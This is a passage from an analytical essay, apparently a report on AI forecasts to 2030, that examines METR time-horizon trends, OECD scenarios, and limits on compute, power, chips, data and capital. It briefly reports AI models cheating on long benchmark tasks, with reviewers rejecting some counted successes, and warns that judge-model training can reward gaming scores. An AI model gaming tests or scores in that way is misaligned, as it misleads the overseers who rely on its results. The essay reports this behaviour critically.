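The published software figures are "24 days" if progress continues and "2 days" if it slows. Both count a day as 24 hours, since 35,000 minutes divided by 1,440 is 24.3 and 3,500 divided by 1,440 is 2.4. The team's upper limit of one month is also a full calendar month of 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends.

METR, however, counts only the time its contractors spend working. In eight-hour days, 35,000 minutes is 73 days, or about three and a half months of full-time work, and 3,500 minutes is a little over seven days. Reading "24 days" as 24 working days therefore underestimates the projection by a factor of three. The written scenario also understates it, describing projects that would take a person roughly a month, considerably less than the scenario's own curve implies.

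The OECD paper also misstates the starting value in its text, which gives GPT-5's task length at 50% success as 217 minutes. The table gives 137 minutes, which matches METR's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so someone probably ran the "2" and the "17" together. The projections use the correct 137 minutes. Eight doublings from 217 minutes would have passed the one-month limit, and the paper would have given ">1 month" instead of "24 days".

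In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR re-estimated its older results with a larger set of tasks. This raised GPT-5's task length by 55%, to about 212 minutes, which is close to the earlier wrong number.

Bengio and colleagues project that AI will complete software tasks of only days by 2030, while "progress continues" has tasks of a month, because the two use different success rates. Both assume that task length doubles every seven months, but Bengio and colleagues start from about 30 minutes at 80% success, and the OECD figures start from 137 minutes at 50%. Eight doublings of GPT-5's 26 minutes at 80% success give about 6,700 minutes, or 14 eight-hour days.

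Most employers would want a success rate above 80%. If the shape of GPT-5's curve stayed the same through all eight doublings, AI systems in mid-2030 would complete tasks of about five working days at 90% success, but of only two and a half hours at 99%. The 99% figure deserves little weight because it comes from the far end of a fitted curve. METR doesn't publish one, since that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Hobbs and colleagues describe the systems in "progress continues" as completing month-long projects with high reliability, but the extrapolation doesn't support that, because half the attempts fail at the task lengths they publish.

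METR responds to complaints about reliability by pointing out that task lengths at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates. It therefore expects task lengths at higher success rates to follow the same trend, with a delay. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They note that performance falls as tasks get longer, and that reaching a success rate fit for professional use may require innovations.

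### The measurements of 2026

The ceiling for software tasks in the "progress stalls" scenario is 274 minutes, or just over four and a half hours. A model had already passed it when the OECD paper came out. Two months earlier, in December 2025, METR published a task length of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The next jump was much larger. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, reached about 12 hours. In mid-January she had predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would reach 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. All three of the OECD's rising curves were at about 3.4 hours in February 2026, and the curve for "progress continues" does not reach 12 hours until early 2027.

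But the error range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and part of the jump comes from the new set of tasks. A fairer comparison starts the curve from GPT-5's revised 212 minutes. If that starting point dates from August 2025, when METR first measured GPT-5, doubling every seven months gives 6.4 hours for February 2026, about half the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but inside its error range. The ceiling for "progress stalls" rises to about seven hours, which is also inside the range.

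Later evidence makes a plateau at that level hard to believe. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report on models that companies had in February and March 2026. The best public models had task lengths of about 12 hours at 50% success (error range 5 to 61 hours) and 1.5 hours at 80% (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR judged that the companies' best internal models probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% and three to four hours at 80%. Bengio and colleagues had projected that AI would reach 80% success on software projects lasting hours in 2027 or 2028.

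However, no one can tell from these numbers which of the three rising curves is right, because the curves are still close together. In December 2026 they are at 7.9 hours if progress slows, 9.1 if it continues and 9.9 if it accelerates. A measurement with a range of 5 to 61 hours is too imprecise to distinguish them. By October 2028 the curves will be at about 27, 81 and 264 hours, and a measurement no more precise than today's might begin to tell them apart, if METR has long enough tasks to make it.

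The main difficulty has been a lack of long tasks. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The January revision expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. The "progress continues" projection ends at 585 hours, about 20 times longer than any task METR had tried when the OECD published it.

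With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut the 50% task lengths of recent models by up to 20%. METR estimates that the mix of tasks often makes the results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks also give models more chances to cheat. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

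These problems probably don't change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. Task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. For "progress continues", a 10% error in the doubling time would mean between 44 and 135 working days in 2030 instead of 73. An error by a factor of 2.3 in the starting value would shift the whole curve by about eight months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

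Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range on their way to the 50-minute horizon of early 2025, so the trend may overstate their progress. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed, so the finding is not a reason to expect a slowdown at longer tasks.

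The choice of which trend to continue matters more than any of this. METR's January revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (4.3 months), down from 165 days in the older data. If that pace held from October 2025 until mid-2030, there would be 13 doublings instead of eight, and task length would reach more than nine years of full-time work. This would still be "progress continues" in the sense that progress would not speed up. A return to doubling every seven months would fall exactly on the OECD's curve for "progress continues", even though it would be slower than progress in 2024 and 2025.

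*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models. Developers could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The essay predicted that growth would fall back toward its earlier rate in 2026 or 2027, once the training took up a large share.

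METR's measurements in November 2026 showed no such stop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they used tasks that were more open-ended and tasks far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

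### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a computer can check. Like other benchmark problems, they are neater than most work. Bengio and colleagues point out that they also don't involve limited resources or coordination with others, so results on them may overstate progress.

METR largely agrees. Its researchers found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it. METR also says that a task length of eight hours would not mean that AI could do a day's work in every job. But it defends the trend, because it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

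Two tests from November 2026 show that AI models still fall far short of people on some tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. In METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

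Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by comparing task lengths on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the METR-style lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. He estimated the METR lengths from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so the ratios include any error in that conversion, and the two companies' methods may not match METR's. But even if he is wrong by a factor of three, the gap is larger than the error ranges of most of METR's estimates.

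If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings of seven months each, AI would reach any given task length in real work about three years later than on the benchmark. The "progress continues" scenario implies 14 working days at 80% success in mid-2030, and this gap would reduce that to a little over three hours. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, but if he is right, the task length for real work has a longer doubling time than the one the OECD used.

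## Can computing power, data and investment keep growing until 2030?

Task lengths rose while developers were rapidly increasing their use of compute, data and money. Extending the trend to 2030 assumes that this rapid growth can continue, which Bengio and colleagues think is technically feasible until about then. They estimate that compute for training the largest models grows about fivefold a year and training datasets grow 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, the performance developers get from a given amount of compute, improves two- to sixfold a year.

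### How much growth is that?

Bengio and colleagues say in different places that compute could grow 125-fold, 3,000-fold or 10,000-fold by 2030, and that chip supply would allow 100,000-fold growth. These figures have different baselines, but they can be compared as multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which was roughly 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times as many as GPT-4.

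| Growth by 2030 | Baseline | Largest run in 2030, in GPT-4s |
|---|---|---|
| 125-fold | Not stated (Grok 4 assumed) | 3,000 |
| 3,000-fold | Largest models of 2025 (Grok 4) | 75,000 |
| 10,000-fold | GPT-4 | 10,000 |
| 100,000-fold (limit set by chips) | GPT-4 | 100,000 |

The 3,000-fold increase is about five years of fivefold annual growth, since 5^5 is 3,125. The 125-fold increase is three years of growth at that rate (5^3), which would have to start in 2027 to end in 2030. Over five years, a 125-fold increase is only 2.6-fold a year, about half the rate Bengio and colleagues quote.

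The 10,000-fold figure comes from older work that assumed compute would grow fourfold a year. Bengio and colleagues use fivefold growth, which would multiply compute by about 78,000 over the seven years from GPT-4 to 2030. They are reassured that chip supply would allow 100,000 times GPT-4's compute when the trend needs only 10,000 times, but at their own growth rate the trend needs about 78,000 times, which removes most of the margin.

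Their statement about efficiency has a similar problem. They write that if efficiency keeps improving at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given level of ability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Compounding gives these savings:

| Improvement per year | After four years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 3-fold (central estimate) | 81-fold | 243-fold |
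| 6-fold (upper bound) | 1,296-fold | 7,776-fold |

A saving of 10 to 100 times is consistent with the lower bound, or with the central estimate over four years. At the upper bound, the saving would exceed 100 times in less than three years. If a regulator uses training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, a threshold set today could then start to miss models as capable as those it covers now much sooner than the report suggests.

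The upper bound may be too high. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which means it fell 2.8-fold a year. The estimate is based on how well models predict the next word, which is only loosely related to how useful they are. The same research attributes 60 to 95% of the performance gains in that period to more compute, more data and larger models, and the rest to better algorithms. Some analysts find that the most important innovations bring little benefit in small models. If they are right, slower growth in compute would slow efficiency gains too, although others disagree.

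Compute for reasoning training rose about tenfold a year, but that growth has to slow in any case as reasoning training takes up more of total compute. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that it would reach the limit set by total compute in 2026.

### Where the limits come from

Most of the case for feasibility rests on one study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. Bengio's team and the OECD team both rely on it, so their agreement adds little evidence. For each constraint, Sevilla's team estimated the total supply in 2030 and the share that one developer could devote to one training run. They then calculated how large a run this would support, assuming better chips and two to nine months of training. Because the inputs are uncertain, they gave each a range and simulated many combinations.

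The table converts their results into GPT-4s. The last column uses the low end of each range to show how fast training runs could still grow each year from Grok 4 in 2025 to 2030.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030, in GPT-4s | Yearly growth at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 500 to 15,000 | 1.8-fold |
| Power across several regions | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2.1-fold |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 | 2.9-fold |
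| Data | 3,000 to 10 million | 2.6-fold |
| Delays in communication between chips | 150,000 to 5 million | 5.7-fold |

Sevilla's team concluded that training runs using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth at the current fivefold rate would lead to runs more than seven times that size, though still within the study's wide ranges for what chip supply and distributed power would allow. The study therefore supports continued rapid growth much better than growth at the current rate.

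Even at the pessimistic ends of the ranges, training runs could roughly double or triple in size each year. A physical shortage of this kind would more naturally lead to the "progress slows" scenario than to "progress stalls".

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again finds that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trends might break. Other work by Epoch AI is less optimistic about particular constraints. Most of the growth rates used in this debate also come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in its data would affect estimates of both the trend and the limits.

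### Power

Sevilla's team started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A training run with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's. But the team expected chips in 2030 to be four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

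Bengio and colleagues give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts of power for the largest training runs in 2030. Their figure of 3,000-fold growth in compute would take more than that. Under the assumptions Sevilla's team used, it would take about 45 gigawatts, more than twice the average consumption of all US data centres in 2024.

It is harder to say whether a developer can get 6 gigawatts. Sevilla's team expected the capacity of US data centres to grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90 in 2030. Other uses, such as ordinary cloud computing, would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, for one run.

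This figure is sensitive to the assumed growth rate because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, and the largest run would get 3 gigawatts. At 20%, the largest run would get about 15 gigawatts. Cloud companies could also give AI some of the capacity meant for other customers if that paid better.

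Companies can solve part of the power problem by paying for gas plants, which they can build in under two years. The team estimated that building and running these plants would add about 20% to the cost of the chips they powered, rising to 40% by 2030. Expanding the grid takes longer. New transmission lines in the United States take about 10 years, and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a connection.

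Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Writing for Epoch AI in October 2025, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but they expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Bengio and colleagues conclude that energy will probably not prevent compute from growing before 2030.

So far, construction has kept up. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. A site Amazon built for Anthropic had about 1.1 gigawatts when it was the largest known. Four more doublings from there would take 40 months and bring the record to about 18 gigawatts, above the top of the range for 2030.

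Construction time is the main reason to doubt that such doublings will continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, whereas a very large data centre typically takes one to three years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four or five years. If each tenfold increase in size takes 18 months, compute grows 4.6-fold a year, but if it takes three years, growth falls to 2.2-fold, even without a shortage of any input. However, Epoch AI also finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the delays may be smaller than it feared.

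Water is a more local problem. A cluster of data centres in Iowa reportedly used 6% of its district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4, and Google stopped a project in Chile after concerns about water use. Hobbs and colleagues doubt that water will be a long-term bottleneck, because newer designs can recirculate water in a closed loop.

The median forecast among experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute is that training and using AI will account for 7.4% of US electricity consumption by the end of 2030. That share of average US generation in 2023 would be about 35 gigawatts, close to the 30 gigawatts that Sevilla's team expected to be available. The forecast covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much power a single training run could get.

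### Chips

A training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Sevilla's team estimated that 100 million (with a range of 20 million to 400 million) could be available for a single run by 2030, enough for 45,000 times GPT-4's compute. This assumes that one developer owns between 10 and 40% of the world's AI chips and uses most of them for training. Bengio and colleagues think chip production could support 100,000-fold growth, about twice the central estimate from Sevilla's team.

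Factories can process enough silicon wafers, but the supply of AI chips is limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished unit, and by high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly. In 2024, this memory was nearly sold out until 2026. Sevilla's team expected output of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with plans for expanding packaging and memory production.

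A chip shortage would probably slow progress for years at a time, since a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. It would be unlikely to stop progress completely, because the chips already in use would still work, and developers could train on them for longer or with better algorithms.

Even if developers have enough chips, the chips may not work together efficiently. They repeatedly exchange results during training, and in very large clusters they spend more of their time waiting for data. Three months after the main study, Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that this waiting limits training runs that use more than about 1,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, or 40 times as much as Grok 4's. If the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit in late 2027.

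They might overcome this limit by processing data in much larger batches, which would require fewer exchanges. Nobody knows how large batches can become before training gets less effective. This is one of the more serious technical objections to the forecast of 10,000 GPT-4s, and Bengio and colleagues don't discuss it.

### Data

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, of high-quality text, and say that training datasets are approaching this limit. But Sevilla's team had already found datasets of 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the estimate must be too low or refer to a narrow category of text. The team estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, excluding duplicates. The total could be as low as 100 trillion for existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data.

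The "Chinchilla" rule gives a rough idea of how far this goes. It recommends about 20 tokens of data for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

Training compute rises with the square of the data, so 30 times more text supports a training run 900 times larger. With 500 trillion tokens, developers could train a model using nearly 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. They would need about 820 trillion tokens to reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 2,200 trillion to reach 75,000 times. If datasets grow 2.5-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they will pass 500 trillion in 2028.

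Pictures and video could extend the supply, but estimates of how much vary widely. Sevilla's team counted each image or second of video as about 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video alone could provide 1,000 to 10,000 trillion. Much of the difference probably comes from how many tokens each group assigns to a second of video, and Sevilla's team called its own figure a very rough guess. More importantly, it is unclear whether training on more video makes a model better at reasoning.

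The alternative is synthetic data, which AI models produce themselves. Like reasoning training, it works best where a computer can check the answers, so that developers can keep only the correct ones. Sevilla's team estimated that generating a whole dataset might take about as much compute as training on it, so a developer would need about twice as much compute for the same model, which would be expensive but not prohibitive.

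In areas where answers cannot be checked automatically, such as strategic planning or creative writing, errors can accumulate from one generation of models to the next, a problem known as model collapse. A shortage of data would therefore slow progress unevenly. Coding and mathematics might keep improving rapidly while other abilities lagged, as in the "narrow tool" variant of "progress stalls".

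### Capital

The largest training runs of 2025 cost about $500 million in compute, and Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Hobbs and colleagues report that these costs rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a run would cost about $11 billion in 2028, already above that range, and about $86 billion in 2030.

The data centres cost more than a single training run, but companies can reuse them for other models and to serve customers. Sevilla's team estimated that the hardware for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They did not try to predict whether anyone would pay for it, but argued that it could be worth the price. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could justify spending trillions on AI that could replace much of their labour.

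That argument depends on models reaching a level of ability that investors cannot yet be sure of. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as expected for its size, which suggests that a technically better model may still not repay its cost. Slow adoption by businesses could also keep returns low.

Investment is the constraint most likely to lead to "progress stalls", because it can fall much faster than the supply of power or chips. A smaller decline would only slow progress. Even after a crash, the existing data centres would still be available, possibly at lower prices. AI would stop improving altogether only if researchers also stopped finding better ways to use them.

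### The position in late 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, but by less than fivefold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from January gave a doubling time of seven months, compared with nine in October. The difference doesn't by itself show a slowdown, because January's headline figure is for total capacity and October's is for new additions.

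If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, its share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. Over five years that share would rise 32-fold, which is possible only if it starts below about 3%.

Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of global compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of it in 2025. Taking over the rest would increase their share about fourfold, enough to cover two years of the difference between growth in the largest training runs and growth in global compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. Leading developers are therefore already growing faster than the industry, but they can't do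 so indefinitely. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in the largest runs will probably fall below fivefold a year before 2030.

Investment is still growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Investment in data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

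However, the companies building most of the data centres are running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

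Share prices matter for training because lower valuations make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money for new clusters. If AI shares fell, existing clusters would keep running, and companies that pay for new ones from their profits could ignore the fall for a while. Companies that depend on outside money could not. Data centres already under construction would still open, so the shortfall would appear a year or more later, when the projects that nobody had started would otherwise have opened.

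Much of the spending pays for running models instead of training them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process and produce for users, was growing much faster than supply. Developers can respond by raising prices or limiting use, which doesn't reduce the compute available for training, or by shifting compute from training to serving users. Sevilla's team assumed that 80% of a developer's compute would go to training new models, which looks optimistic given strong demand from paying customers. Developers also use the same chips for research experiments, which leaves fewer for the largest training runs.

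Manufacturers have increased their output of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. A shortage of ordinary memory makes phones and computers more expensive but hardly affects training, whereas a lack of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Nvidia and its competitors can deliver, and so how large training runs can become.

US export controls affect training directly, but mainly in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of restricted chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, less than a tenth of the $35 billion cost of Anthropic and Amazon's largest site. The controls can keep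 Chinese developers behind, but the four scenarios describe the best systems anywhere, and US developers build most of those.

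## Will current training methods overcome the remaining weaknesses?

AI could stop improving if training methods stopped working, even if developers had all the compute and data they wanted. The four scenarios differ most on whether these methods will keep working. Hobbs and colleagues list six areas in which AI lagged behind people in October 2025: continual learning, self-monitoring over long tasks, novel problems, creativity, social interaction and physical work. Nearly all of these weaknesses remain in 2030 in the scenario where progress stalls, while only the weakness in physical work remains in the scenario where it accelerates.

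### What scaling laws predict

Much of the confidence in current methods comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and training compute to its performance. In its simplest form, a scaling law for compute looks like this:

error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. Researchers find the constants a and b by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. If b is 0.05, a typical value for language models, ten times as much compute lowers the error by 11%. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, which would lower the error by 21% each time.

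According to Bengio and colleagues, these scaling patterns have held while models grew about a millionfold, which is why developers and investors rely on them. But the patterns come from past data, and existing theories only partly explain why they hold, so a curve that fits every model so far may not fit the next larger one.

A lower error also does not necessarily make a model more useful. A small improvement in predicting text may bring a valuable new ability, or nothing that a customer would notice. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers suddenly, once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

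The main test case in 2025 was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. On LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote, users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, although it cost 15 times as much per output token. Hobbs and colleagues cite accounts from people involved in its development that suggest scaling had brought weaker gains than before, but Bengio and colleagues describe its technical improvements as consistent with scaling laws. They could both be right if the model's error fell as expected but the model didn't become much more useful.

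LMArena's users did not prefer GPT-5 to the older models either. Yet GPT-5 correctly answered 99.6% of questions from a competitive high-school mathematics exam, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. It also correctly answered 86% of a set of expert-level science questions, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that users missed GPT-4o's warmer tone, and that few of them ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference.

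GPT-5 is poor evidence for either side of the argument about scaling, though both have cited it. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model, and Bengio and colleagues think it was probably less than for GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 shows that developers had found other ways to improve models, but it doesn't show what a much larger pretraining run would have achieved.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

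The most important of those other ways is reasoning training, which rewards a model for right answers. Some developers also reward correct intermediate steps. The training takes enormous numbers of attempts, so checking each one has to be automatic, inexpensive and accurate. Mathematics and programming suit this unusually well, because a computer can compare a number with the correct answer, run a program or verify a formal proof.

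Most work cannot be checked immediately by software. The electrical firm in the earlier examples can check a calculation of the load on a cable this way, but not whether a tender is persuasive. The council gives one verdict, weeks later, and it depends partly on what rival firms charged. Nobody can collect a million such verdicts, and a model that learned from them might learn mostly about the rivals.

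Researchers are trying to get around this by training a second model to act as the judge. That could work wherever judging an answer is easier than producing it, but Bengio and colleagues called the approach largely theoretical. It also risks training the first model to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the work well.

Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training would reach the limit set by total compute in 2026, and could then grow only about fourfold a year. Their figures for the earlier growth are confusing because they give a rate of tenfold a year in the text, but their chart extends a tenfold jump between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, released only four months apart.

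Suppose reasoning training took 1% of training compute when o3 came out in April 2025. If it grew tenfold every four months, it would reach the limit after ten months, in early 2026. If it grew tenfold a year, it would take five years. The expected date of 2026 therefore fits the faster rate much better.

Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether the slowdown came when expected. If it did, it has not yet visibly slowed progress in mathematics or programming, where results in 2026 were far better than in 2025.

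### Memory and long tasks

The table summarises what happens to each weakness by 2030 in the four scenarios.

| Weakness | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Notes and long inputs only | Better recall, but few new skills after release | Some learning on the job, through regular retraining | Continual learning without special effort |
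| Self-monitoring | Systems lose the thread in long tasks | Systems correct errors over hours or days | Systems correct errors over about a month | No limit on length or complexity |
| Novel problems | Systems struggle | Researcher-level work on structured problems | Better than experts at many structured problems | Better than experts at almost all reasoning |
| Creativity | As in 2025 | Slightly better | One level higher on the OECD scale | Human level |
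| Social interaction | People have to adapt to the AI | Fluent with one person, simple exchanges with several | Lasting relationships with several people | Fits easily into groups |
| Robotics | Simple tasks in controlled places | Harder tasks in controlled places | Some complex tasks elsewhere | Complex tasks in many industries, mostly below human level |

Unlike people, AI systems in October 2025 generally did not pick up knowledge and skills gradually as they worked. They could process a lot of text at once, in some cases as much as eight novels, but often overlooked relevant details in the middle of it and lost it when the session ended. They could also save notes to a database and look them up later. To change the model itself, developers had to train it further, edit particular facts inside it, or train a new one, and people usually had to start and direct that process.

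The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed did not know whether better versions of these workarounds would be enough. A project from August 2026 suggests that they can achieve a lot. Anthropic had its Claude models formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting an accepted proof so that a computer can check every step. People had expected this to take years, but dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days. The final proof uses about 29,500 of the roughly 30,300 theorems they proved.

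They relied on a shared graph of theorems. According to Anthropic's account of the project, each proof was attached to its theorem once the system had accepted it, so that later work could build on it. This let the project accumulate knowledge without the model itself having to learn. But everything in the graph was a precise statement with a verified proof. An experienced estimator's sense of which school contracts tend to go wrong would be much harder to write down in that form, and the "progress continues" scenario requires systems to learn at least some knowledge of that kind.

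The Fermat project also suggests progress in self-monitoring, because its proof of 13 million lines is coherent. By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2025 that step-by-step reasoning often went off track in long tasks or got lost in unproductive directions. Bengio and colleagues add that a single pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's whole task.

However, the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that rejects any step that does not follow, so they found out about mistakes immediately. Most workers have no such check. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can stay coherent over very long tasks when something outside the model catches its errors, but weaker evidence that it can catch them by itself.

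### Mathematics as the test of novel problems

Hobbs and colleagues argued that AI systems could solve complex problems but sometimes failed on unfamiliar ones, even those that people find easy. Some experts thought this was because the systems mainly memorise examples and interpolate between them, and that their huge store of knowledge hid weak reasoning. Others pointed to studies of models' internal workings, which found that models form new abstract concepts and use them to make predictions.

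Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this because their answers cannot be in the training data. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of them. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the function's non-trivial zeros (the inputs where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones) lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

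In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous record of 41.6%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model tried 650 ideas that did not work and used about 60 subordinate agents. Scientific American reports that the people supervising it did little more than encourage it, with messages such as "keep going". Anthropic says the model recommended that a human number theorist check its findings, which is a modest sign of the self-monitoring that systems lacked in 2025.

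Almost nobody took this as a sign that a full proof was near. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that none of these approaches offered a path to proving the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either. They may well have been right about the techniques, since the eventual proof came from a different idea.

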